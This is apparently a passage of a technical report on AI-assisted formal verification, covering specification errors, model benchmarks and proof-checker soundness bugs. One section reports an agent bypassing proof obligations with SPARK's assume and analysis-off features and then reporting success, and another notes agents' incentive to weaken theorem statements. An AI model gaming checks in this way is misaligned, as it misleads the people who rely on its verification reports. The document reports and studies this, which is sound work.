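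One defect was in the code for FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a key. Its encoder turns a string of secret bits into a matrix of numbers modulo q. Longa, Bos and colleagues (2026), in *FrodoKEM*, define the encoding of a value v as

v × q / 2^B

Here B is the number of bits stored in each matrix entry, which depends on the version of FrodoKEM. If q = 2^16, the value 5 becomes 20,480 when B = 4 and 40,960 when B = 3.

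The encoder's contract did not require the number of bits per entry, B, to match the chosen version. Both numbers in the example fit in 16 bits, so using the wrong B causes no overflow, and the solvers can prove every obligation. Encoding a value and then decoding it may not reveal the mistake, because the decoder reverses the encoder for any B they share. A known-answer test can expose it because the published results use the correct B.

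The missing property is a short formula in a public document. Philipp therefore wants standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications alongside their prose standards. An agent could then prove that its encoder satisfies the official formula instead of its own reading of the text.

### A transposed key derivation

Another defect was in SSH. The two computers first agree on a shared secret K and a hash H of the messages they exchanged. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *SSH Transport Layer Protocol*, specify how to derive the initial values and keys for encryption and authentication:

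key = HASH(K || H || X || session_id)

The symbol || joins strings, and X is a letter from A to F that identifies the key's purpose. For instance, C gives the key that encrypts data from client to server, and D gives the key for the opposite direction.

The agent put the inputs to its key derivation in the wrong order, and its contracts did not include the formula. If a program put H before K, the hash function would still return a string of the right length, so there would be no run-time error. Two copies of the program would derive the same wrong keys and communicate normally. Tests that an agent wrote from the same misunderstanding would also pass.

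A connection to OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, would fail because OpenSSH would derive different keys. Philipp did not audit the agent's tests separately but relied on connections to OpenSSH and strongSwan, an established IKEv2 program, as the independent check.

Philipp also suggests having several agents write the same program from the same standard and comparing the results. This is an old technique called N-version programming, which used to be too expensive for most projects. It could expose a misreading that only one agent made. But agents running on the same model might well misread a sentence in the same way, so they would be a weaker check than OpenSSH.

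### Errors that only an attacker would trigger

The encoder and key derivation defects are relatively easy to notice because both can stop a program from working with correct implementations. Some security errors do not interfere with normal connections. Ylonen and Lonvick require each computer to reject Diffie–Hellman values outside the range from 1 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. OpenSSH never sends such a value in normal use, so a program without the check would pass every ordinary connection test. A client that accepted any server's key without verifying it would also pass these tests.

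People could add both checks to the contracts, but only if they noticed that the checks were missing. Contracts on individual procedures also do not prove that the whole exchange keeps a secret from someone who controls the network. Philipp acknowledges that none of the project's checks cover the security of the protocols' logic, and proposes adding Tamarin, a tool for symbolic proofs of the kind used for Signal's handshake.

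The choice of contract also matters for timing. FrodoKEM generates small random errors by comparing a random number t with each entry in a table and counting the entries that are smaller. Because the entries are in increasing order, a programmer could save time by stopping at the first one that is not smaller. The result would be the same, so the code would still satisfy a contract that covers only the result, but its running time would depend on a secret. Longa and colleagues therefore require the loop to go through the whole table.

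### Getting a clean report without a proof

Philipp found that when the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and then reported success. SPARK makes this easy because an agent can use some of its features to remove an obligation it cannot prove. The line `pragma Assume (X < Integer'Last);` makes GNATprove accept the condition without proof, and the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off` excludes code from analysis. Developers need such features, for example to describe hardware or to connect SPARK to a library in another language.

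Philipp relied on written instructions to the agent and human review to prevent this. A program can do part of the job more reliably. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post on an Ada forum, describes a test in which models write code to fit 26 given specifications. The test automatically rejects any submission that contains either feature or for which GNATprove generated no checks. The second rule was added after the test's developer mistakenly counted an empty report as a success. Under these rules, a 30-billion-parameter model running on a desktop computer solved 25 of the 26 tasks.

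Banning all unproved checks would be too strict for much real software. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* instead requires a second person to review every justification for an unproved check, including each use of `pragma Assume`. This works if justifications are rare, but if an agent produced hundreds, people would be left with the kind of review work that proof is supposed to remove.

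### Writing new code or proving old code

Developers writing new code can choose a language and design that suit the prover. SPARK's pointer rules, which resemble Rust's, forbid doubly linked lists, where each item points to both its neighbours. Developers can choose another data structure for new code, while someone verifying an old C library has to reason about the structure it already uses or rewrite that part first.

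Existing libraries can also need far more proof, as the ones in OSS-Verify did. At SPARK's Silver level, solvers prove most obligations from the program and its contracts. However, Philipp's proofs cover only source code, unlike OSS-Verify's.

Proofs can make new code faster, because a compiler can omit run-time checks for errors that have been proved impossible. On one 32-bit processor, SPARKNaCl creates a digital signature more than three times as fast as TweetNaCl, the C library it is based on. TweetNaCl's developers aimed for very short code rather than speed, so SPARKNaCl would not necessarily outperform the fastest C libraries.

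Full specifications reduce the advantage. Chapman and colleagues report that a SPARK library for one kind of search tree needed contracts twice as long as the code and additional proof code five times as long. Proofs like this can also break when the tools change. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes a SPARK proof that stopped passing with a newer version of the prover. Its author expected the repair to take several days by hand and gave the job to an agent.

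New code also lacks the years of use that reveal undocumented requirements. When OSS-Verify finds a bug in a library, the patch can reach the people who already use that library. Philipp's agent can only find bugs in its own programs, which protect nobody until someone takes on the work and expense of replacing existing software with them.

A replacement that keeps the old interface avoids some of this difficulty. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents wrote a verified garbage collector, the part of a programming language's software that frees unused memory. This collector can directly replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0. Agents also wrote a verified version of TLS 1.3 that can exchange data with OpenSSL. Each project has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. AdaCore's *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (2026) proposes using agents to move old safety-critical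 C programs into SPARK while reusing much of the existing work.

Writing new software is most attractive where a public standard defines its behaviour and independent programs are available to test it against, as with TLS and SSH. A replacement for Linux would be much harder to specify because users depend on many details of how the existing kernel behaves, so it is more practical to prove components of that kernel.

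## How specifications are written, and how they go wrong

Philipp's agent discharged almost 50,000 proof obligations but still got SSH's key derivation wrong, because no contract included the derivation formula. The other proofs depend just as much on their specifications, which came from quite different sources.

| Case | Where the specification came from | Length | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
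| seL4 | Verification experts wrote it | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | The project's own team |
| SymCrypt | Engineers formalised public standards | Depends on the standard | Microsoft's engineers, against the standard |
| OSS-Verify | A tool combined existing test harnesses with models of RISC-V and Linux | One short harness per theorem, plus the shared models | Mainly the libraries' developers, who wrote the harnesses for fuzzing |
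| xv6 | Agents drafted much of it, and two researchers chose the main abstractions | 6,660 lines, plus external models | The two researchers |
| Signal | Researchers drafted it with AI models | About 18,000 lines | Human experts |
| Philipp's SPARK software | An agent worked from public standards | Contracts throughout 77,700 lines | The agent's supervisor |

At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 49 hours for seL4's specification and 180 for Signal's, but only minutes for a typical harness.

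### Four kinds of failure

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates several failures with a small search problem. Given a sorted array and a number k, a program must return the leftmost position of k, or −1 if k is absent. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from zero.

A specification may omit a needed property. For example, if it requires the returned position to contain k but doesn't require it to be the leftmost such position, a program that returns 3 satisfies it.

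A specification may also contain a wrong property. If it never allows −1, it is impossible to satisfy when k is absent, so the proof of a correct program fails and someone investigates. The error is harder to notice when the program contains it too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) lists confusing the median with the midpoint between the smallest and largest values among the mistakes in human-written specifications. For 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2 and the midpoint is 5, so a program that returned 5 would satisfy the mistaken specification.

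A third kind of failure is a false assumption about callers. Suppose the precondition requires every entry to be larger than the one before. A binary search that starts in the middle and stops at the first match it finds is then correct, because k can occur only once. The array above contains repeated entries, and the search wrongly returns 2 for it. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover callers that pass such an array.

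Finally, a theorem can be true only because its hypothesis is impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one system the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. An impossible hypothesis implies anything, so the false statement became a provable theorem. All four specially trained translators in the test often made false statements true in this or a similar way, while general-purpose models did so much less.

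Swapping two quantifiers can also make a theorem trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, meaning that there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Swapping the quantifiers turns this into the claim that for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of every function because x can be y itself.

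Overly weak specifications are the most dangerous because they make proofs easier. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose the specification of a sorting routine only requires its output to be in order:

out[i] ≤ out[i + 1] whenever both positions exist

A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbouring entries to compare. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but still allows [0, 0, 0] as the result of sorting [3, 1, 2]. Requiring both lists to contain the same values is better, but [1, 2, 2] would still pass as the result of sorting [1, 1, 2]. The full repair counts how often each value occurs:

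count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v

This clause requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. For a list of integers, the two clauses together allow exactly one result. The smallest value has to come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

The counting clause also catches a plausible programming mistake. Bubble sort repeatedly goes through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose it uses AdaCore's faulty swap from the previous section, which leaves both variables with the old value of the second. On [3, 1, 2], the first swap replaces 3 with 1, and the sort returns [1, 1, 2].

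If the program makes n − 1 passes over n entries, its output is always in order, because each position ends up holding the smallest value that was originally there or later in the list. An agent could therefore prove that the program satisfies the ordering clause and the length requirement, but not the counting clause, because the 3 has disappeared.

The repaired specification still leaves some choices open. If the list contains customer records sorted by name, two customers with the same name may appear in either order. The specification also places no limit on running time.

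Expert reviewers can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required each element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". An automated check found that an empty list always satisfies it. The fix was to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

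### WPA2 and the KRACK attack

One instructive specification failure involved WPA2, a security protocol for Wi-Fi. In October 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* described KRACK, an attack on the handshake that protected Wi-Fi networks used to set up encryption. The handshake was 14 years old, and researchers had proved it secure.

A phone and an access point begin with a shared secret, usually based on the Wi-Fi password. In simplified form, the handshake has four messages:

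1. The access point sends a random number a.
2. The phone picks a random number s, computes the session key K = Combine(secret, a, s) and sends s.
3. The access point computes the same K and confirms it.
4. The phone acknowledges the third message and installs K, which means that it starts using K to encrypt data.

The phone gives each frame of data a packet number n, which rises by one every time. To encrypt a message m, it computes a stream of bits F(K, n) and sends

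c = m ⊕ F(K, n)

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If the phone uses the same n twice with the same K, the two streams are identical and cancel out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

With the stream 1011, for example, the messages 0110 and 0011 become 1101 and 1000. Combining these two gives 0101, the same result as combining the original messages. An attacker who can guess one message can therefore compute the other without knowing K.

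KRACK makes the phone reuse packet numbers. Wi-Fi frames often get lost, so an access point resends the third message if it doesn't receive the fourth. The attacker, positioned between the two devices, blocks the fourth message. When the phone receives the third message again, it installs K a second time and resets its packet number, so its next frames reuse numbers it has already used with K.

*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, identifies the proof as a 2005 analysis by He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell. In slides, Vanhoef (2017) summarises the proof as showing that the negotiated key stays secret. KRACK does not contradict this, because the attacker never learns that key.

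The model behind the proof left out key installation. It did not describe when a device starts to use K, so it could not represent a device that installs K twice and resets its packet number. The missing property is short:

no device encrypts two different frames with the same key and the same packet number

One lost message is enough to violate it. The failure also involved an assumption about callers. Data encryption is secure only if whatever installs the key never resets the packet number while that key is in use.

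The result was worse on Android 6, where the Wi-Fi software erased its copy of the key after installing it. This is normally a sensible precaution, but when the third message arrived again, the software installed a key made entirely of zeros, which any attacker could use.

The fix for KRACK is to avoid reinstalling a key that is already in use. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, by Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, later presented the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to detect the attack. The attack appears in the model without the fixes, and the researchers could prove that the keys stay secret once the fixes are added. The standard that defines WPA2 runs to more than 3,000 pages, so researchers have to decide which parts to model.

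### Language models as specification writers

Researchers have measured how well models write specifications, mostly for small programming exercises. In the *CLEVER* benchmark (2025), a model turns an English description into a Lean specification and then must prove it equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. The *VERINA* benchmark (2025) tests specifications, programs and proofs separately, and compares each specification with a human-written one on test cases.

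In the first tests on CLEVER, models got only 3 of 161 specifications accepted and went from a description to a verified program only once. Sosso and colleagues tried again in 2026 with newer agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 specifications accepted over three runs. The benchmark itself caused most of the remaining failures. Sosso's team found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding.

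Lean's notation caused 48 of the 80 errors. In 15 cases, the specification used "and" instead of "if ... then". An invented example is "for every i, i < n and out[i] ≥ 0". No program can satisfy this, because it is false whenever i ≥ n.

A successful proof often failed to reveal these errors. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the flawed entries and proved that they met the flawed specifications.

Four later studies score specifications differently. Agarwal and colleagues run each specification on hidden tests from programming contests. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines tests with AI judges. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each test into a small theorem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models a written requirement and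 a C program that violates it, without mentioning the error. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The table gives results for one attempt per task.

| Test | Tasks | What a specification must do | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLEVER* | 161 short exercises in Lean | Be provably equivalent to a hidden specification | 1.9% in 2025; Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% |
| *VERINA* | 189 short exercises in Lean | Agree with a human-written specification on tests | Claude Opus 5, 77.8%; AuXSpec's larger model, 84.5% |
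| Yang and colleagues | 164 short exercises in Rocq | Provably accept correct outputs, with no proof that it accepts a wrong one | Gemini 3 Pro, 28.1% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems in Verus | Give the right verdict on every test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.8%; GPT-5.3-Codex, 57.8% |
| *AuXSpec* | 300 exercises in Lean | Pass tests and satisfy AI judges | Claude Opus 5, 57.7%; AuXSpec's larger model, 65.7% |
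| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 903 faulty C programs | Fail verification and agree with the requirement on tests | GPT-5.5, 26.0% |

The scoring explains some of the differences. When Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to prove the test theorems for human-written specifications, only 50 of 164 passed every correct case. The model's own specifications passed the whole procedure 46 times, so 28.1% is close to the highest score possible with this method.

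Models are still worse at writing specifications than code. Claude Opus 5 wrote acceptable programs for 93.0% of the AuXSpec exercises but acceptable specifications for only 57.7%. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

A lack of specialised training may partly explain the low scores. AuXSpec's larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 4.5% before such training and 65.7% afterwards. Stronger general models also came out in late 2026, so none of these scores shows a lasting limit.

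The test on faulty C programs is closest to the job of verifying old code. Its 26.0% result probably understates what models can do, because the researchers turned off the models' thinking mode and could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications. GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 faulty programs pass. Of these specifications, 27 had copied the program's wrong behaviour and the other six were too weak.

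One exercise shows how this can happen, although the program in it was correct. The requirement defines the number of cells in a growing diamond one step at a time:

r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied that formula into the postcondition. Verification succeeded immediately, but it would have succeeded even if the formula had been wrong. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it wrote the step-by-step definition, and the solvers could not carry out the necessary induction.

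### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Someone first has to decide whether to prove memory safety, first-in-first-out order or a guarantee that some thread always makes progress, and also whether memory allocation can fail and which operations are indivisible.

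In one test, Claude had to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude's description bore little relation to Etcd's code and was almost exactly the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

Runtime Verification sells specification work, but others report the same experience. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, formalised 30 pages of new security arguments in Lean. Claude wrote the proofs largely by itself. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review.

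Claude could not find a good definition of an interactive protocol, so people designed one. Claude also repeatedly put quantifiers in the wrong order, and it defined attackers who knew less at each round than a real attacker would. A protocol can be proved secure against such an attacker and still be broken by a real one. Dalal recommends writing the trusted definitions by hand and using the model only for proofs.

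Definitions can also make up much of a formalisation. They accounted for more than 60% of the Lean code in Galois' 2025 experiment with Claude Code. However, not all definitions need equal care. Spiwack at first forgot parts of a 50-line invariant for his SAT solver. This slowed him down, but it could not have made the final theorem misleading, because an invariant is part of the proof.

The opposing argument is that many useful properties are short, general and reusable. OSS-Verify, for example, used essentially the same theorem for all 239 entry points. Lahiri considers validating specifications the central bottleneck, but notes that one well-chosen invariant about a data structure can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

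This argument is convincing for memory errors, where most of the work is in the proof and the model of the machine. It is weaker for protocols. The rule that would have exposed KRACK is also short and applies to many kinds of encryption, but it helps only if someone thinks to include it and models the protocol step that violates it. The access rules of a particular power station would not be general or reusable.

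### Ways to check a specification

One remedy is to run the specification as a program. Given the input [3, 1, 2] and the output [], the ordering clause for the sorting routine returns "true", which makes the omission obvious. A computer cannot evaluate every formula, though. The statement "n = a × b for some a and b greater than 1" ranges over infinitely many numbers, but a program can check it if the specification limits a and b to numbers up to n. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus tool to translate more specifications of this limited kind into ordinary Rust.

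These tests need wrong answers as well as right ones. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed 76.6% of the time when the tests contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs reduced this to 57.8%. Many of the added cases came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. Asking the same model to judge its own specifications worked less well than testing them. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test.

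AuXSpec writes each postcondition twice, once as a formula and once as a program that answers yes or no, and proves that the two agree. Trying to prove this exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 exercises that had already passed the tests and the judges. But a human review of 300 exercises found nine in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

Another remedy is to prove sanity theorems, simple statements that should follow from a good specification. For the sorting routine, one such theorem is that the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3], which is provable with the counting clause and false without it. Trying to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses alone can reveal that the theorem is empty, and would have done so in the 3^x = 5 example. The xv6 adequacy theorem has a similar purpose to these checks.

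Even the comparison between two specifications may need a sanity theorem. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other, so two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a working program that satisfies each specification.

One way to test a specification is to plant realistic bugs in the code and check whether the specification rules them out. DeepMind did this with two old flaws in Signal's code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to Dafny by adding test statements that should fail. Of 110 programs, four had specifications with preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong. When the verifier accepted a statement that should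 have failed, the researchers sent the result back to Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all four specifications.

A planted bug is informative only if the model includes the behaviour that the bug affects. Nobody could have planted a repeated key installation in the 2005 model of WPA2, because the model had no installation step. Proofs about compiled code are less exposed to this problem, at least for behaviour inside the program.

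Independent drafts can reveal both errors and ambiguities. Sosso and colleagues used Claude's work to list 81 flawed CLEVER entries, including one with a faulty helper definition. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote their own specifications and compared them with CLEVER's. Including problems they noticed during later proofs, the two models together identified 77 of the 81 and raised eight false alarms. However, all three models used the same prompts and could all make the same misreading. Hiding the program from whoever drafts its specification may also be safer, given how often GPT-5.5 followed faulty code.

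When two drafts disagree, both may be reasonable. Removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or deleting both. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which finds inputs on which candidate programs differ and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The method depends on the user recognising the right answer, which is harder for questions such as what a phone should do if the third message of a handshake arrives twice.

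## What the proofs take on trust

A proof with the right specification can still fail to protect a system if the checker, the machine model, the surrounding software or the processor is wrong. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, with proofs in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, with proofs in Rocq.

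The researchers read the code and specifications, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They also wrote a fuzzer that produced faults that occur in real networks and disks, such as duplicated packets and half-finished writes. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server that crashed while replacing its saved data could lose it |
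| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make a tool accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server relied on one call to the operating system to return a client's whole request. When the call returned only the first part, the server crashed trying to decode it. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer value.

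One crash happened inside code that Rocq had generated from a verified program. A function called itself once for every log entry that a recovering server had missed. When more than 500,000 entries were missing, the function ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The study provides less evidence about checkers, operating systems and hardware, because the researchers did not look for bugs there.

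### A verified compression library

In 2026, ten AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompression reverses compression:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This holds for every compression level and all data smaller than 2^30 bytes, or one gigabyte. A later version, described in slides from Lean, lets the caller set the size limit.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break the library. The author removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know that the code was verified, and told it to look for flaws. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code almost 106 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find one in Lean's run-time system, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use to manage memory.

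When a program asks for an array of n bytes, the run-time system adds 24 bytes for its own records. It stores the sum in 64 bits, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes wraps around:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 23 (mod 2^64)

The program gets 23 bytes and may write far past their end. A fix was still pending when the post appeared in April.

The agent also crashed the program with a tiny archive whose header listed several exabytes of data. The code that reads archive headers had no proofs, and it tried to reserve that much memory without checking the listed size against the size of the file.

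Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which treats compression and decompression as mathematical functions. The overflow is in supporting code that the program executes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Proofs about machine code, such as those for OSS-Verify and Signal, can cover that code too.

### Hidden axioms and unsound checkers

Every statement follows from a contradiction or an impossible hypothesis. If an unsound checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1, an agent can use that result to "prove" that any program is safe.

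An axiom can have the same effect in a sound checker. Lean lets users run compiled code during a proof and trust the answer, which is faster than having the checker work through the calculation but adds an axiom stating that the compiled code was right. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. The company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

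Lean's editor showed its usual signs of success, but the list of axioms included an extra one. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem within hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

The list of axioms can be incomplete. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, reports that Rocq's command for listing assumptions can miss an unsafe setting. Rocq's separate checking program rejects the affected files, so users who run it are protected from this flaw.

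Checkers also have soundness bugs. Lean's developers fixed two in one week of July 2026. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered the first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the checker, which Lean's recommended procedure for checking dishonest proofs already prevented.

The second was more serious because it could defeat that procedure too. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because the checker skipped a necessary check. The developers submitted a fix an hour after receiving a bug report.

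Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a similar history. The project keeps a public list of critical bugs going back to version 8.0. Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records a flaw in Rocq's protection against logical paradoxes, reported in August. Fedora, a version of Linux, offered repaired packages by early October.

A repaired checker can recheck old proofs. Any proof that relied on the bug should fail, while the others normally pass unchanged. This makes a checker bug easier to recover from than a wrong specification, if someone has kept the proofs.

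### Checking a proof twice

A second, independently written checker should catch many of the first one's mistakes. Kumar's proof also passed an older version of nanoda, a Lean checker written in Rust. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda did not have the official checker's bug, but the proof exploited an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had only just fixed.

In an account of the incident quoted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs. But users need current versions of both checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied the design of that part. Writing a checker in another programming language adds little protection if its design is copied.

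Using independent checkers also protects better against accidental errors than against a deliberate search for flaws. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one invalid proof in a million, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept about one in a trillion. But an agent that can read both checkers' source code can search for an invalid proof that both accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

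The Lean project runs a public comparison of proof checkers. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, in languages from Rust to COBOL, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official checker and several independent ones judged all of these correctly, while one written in Fortran accepted six invalid proofs. The tests cover known mistakes, so a perfect score is weaker evidence that a checker is free of new ones.

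A second check can take little processor time. The fastest entry needed about a minute to check Lean's main mathematics library, compared with 34 minutes for the official checker. Lean's release notes list other bugs that the procedure for dishonest proofs would miss unless it included an external checker.

People can also verify the checker, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes work towards this. It reports that soundness bugs entered Lean's checker as developers extended it, for example with faster arithmetic on large numbers. A proof about one version of the checker would need updating after such changes.

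### Keel, a verified checker inside Linux

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the running kernel. The kernel first analyses each program to make sure that it is safe, but the analysis is simple and rejects some safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so its end is at most

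u + (800 − u) = 800

The kernel tracks the start and the length separately, each only as a range from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

BCF, a set of patches for Linux, lets software outside the kernel supply the missing argument as a proof. In this case the proof takes 33 steps, and a checker inside the kernel accepts or rejects it. This is a form of the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to build into hardware.

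BCF's checker was about 5,000 lines of C and had no correctness proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalising it. The checker accepted some steps without checking them and could read or write the wrong memory. Several of its rules were false in machine arithmetic.

One rule relied on the fact that, for whole numbers, if a is positive and y × a < x × a, then y < x. But in signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2 even though 64 is not less than 0. The rule is valid only if the product has enough bits, and BCF's checker did not require this. The researchers confirmed that a kernel using this checker would accept false proofs.

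Keel replaces the checker with C code proved sound in Lean, meaning that the code accepts a proof only if the unsafe case is impossible. The theorems also rule out memory errors and guarantee that time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size, so a malicious proof cannot stall the kernel.

Cai and colleagues compared the two checkers on 1,588 real program files. Both kernels loaded the same 1,226 files and rejected the same 362, so this comparison alone would not have revealed any of the bugs. Keel also accepted all 1,522 separate test proofs that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected. Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall but used slightly more memory.

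More than 65,000 lines of Lean connect the C code to its specification and resource limits. Users must still trust the kernel code that decides what needs proving, the models of C and of the kernel functions that Keel calls, the tool that prints the C code, and the compiler.

### Modelling x86 and Linux

OSS-Verify's theorems concern RISC-V programs that use musl, a small standard library for tasks such as managing memory and text. Most programs on x86 servers use glibc, which is more complicated. Leip describes how Zellic and V12, two security companies, started modeling x86 in Lean in September 2026.

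The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V, and glibc adds more work. Before a simple C program reaches its own first function, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. Glibc also examines the processor to choose among optimised versions of some routines. The version of its string-comparison routine in Zellic's proof has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and four jumps.

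Zellic published a theorem that covers a complete program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the program's main function must end in a specified way. A run may instead crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can output before the crash.

The theorem assumes that the program runs on the same processor model as Zellic's test system, that requests to Linux for memory always succeed, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a server that runs out of memory, and it may not cover a newer processor, because glibc could select different code for it.

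Engineers test a processor model by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip, with the same initial register and memory contents, and comparing the results. Random tests cover many combinations, while hand-written ones target special cases such as overflow, division by zero and forbidden memory accesses. A disagreement may reveal an error in the model, the manual or the chip.

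These tests cover only a sample of cases, so they cannot show that the model has no errors. Manuals also leave some results undefined. A model should allow every permitted result, but a test on one chip may only ever show one of them. The official RISC-V model still contained a bug when Kaashoek and Zeldovich used it for xv6.

Models of operating systems need similar tests. For example, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a fuzzer that tried the partial writes and duplicate packets that Verdi's and Chapar's developers had overlooked.

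### Attacks outside the model

Most of these models do not represent time, so their theorems, like seL4's, do not rule out timing leaks. If a model also records which branches a program takes and which memory addresses it accesses, a proof can rule out some of these leaks by showing that neither depends on secrets.

Speculative execution can defeat even that kind of proof. A processor often predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of them may remain in its cache.

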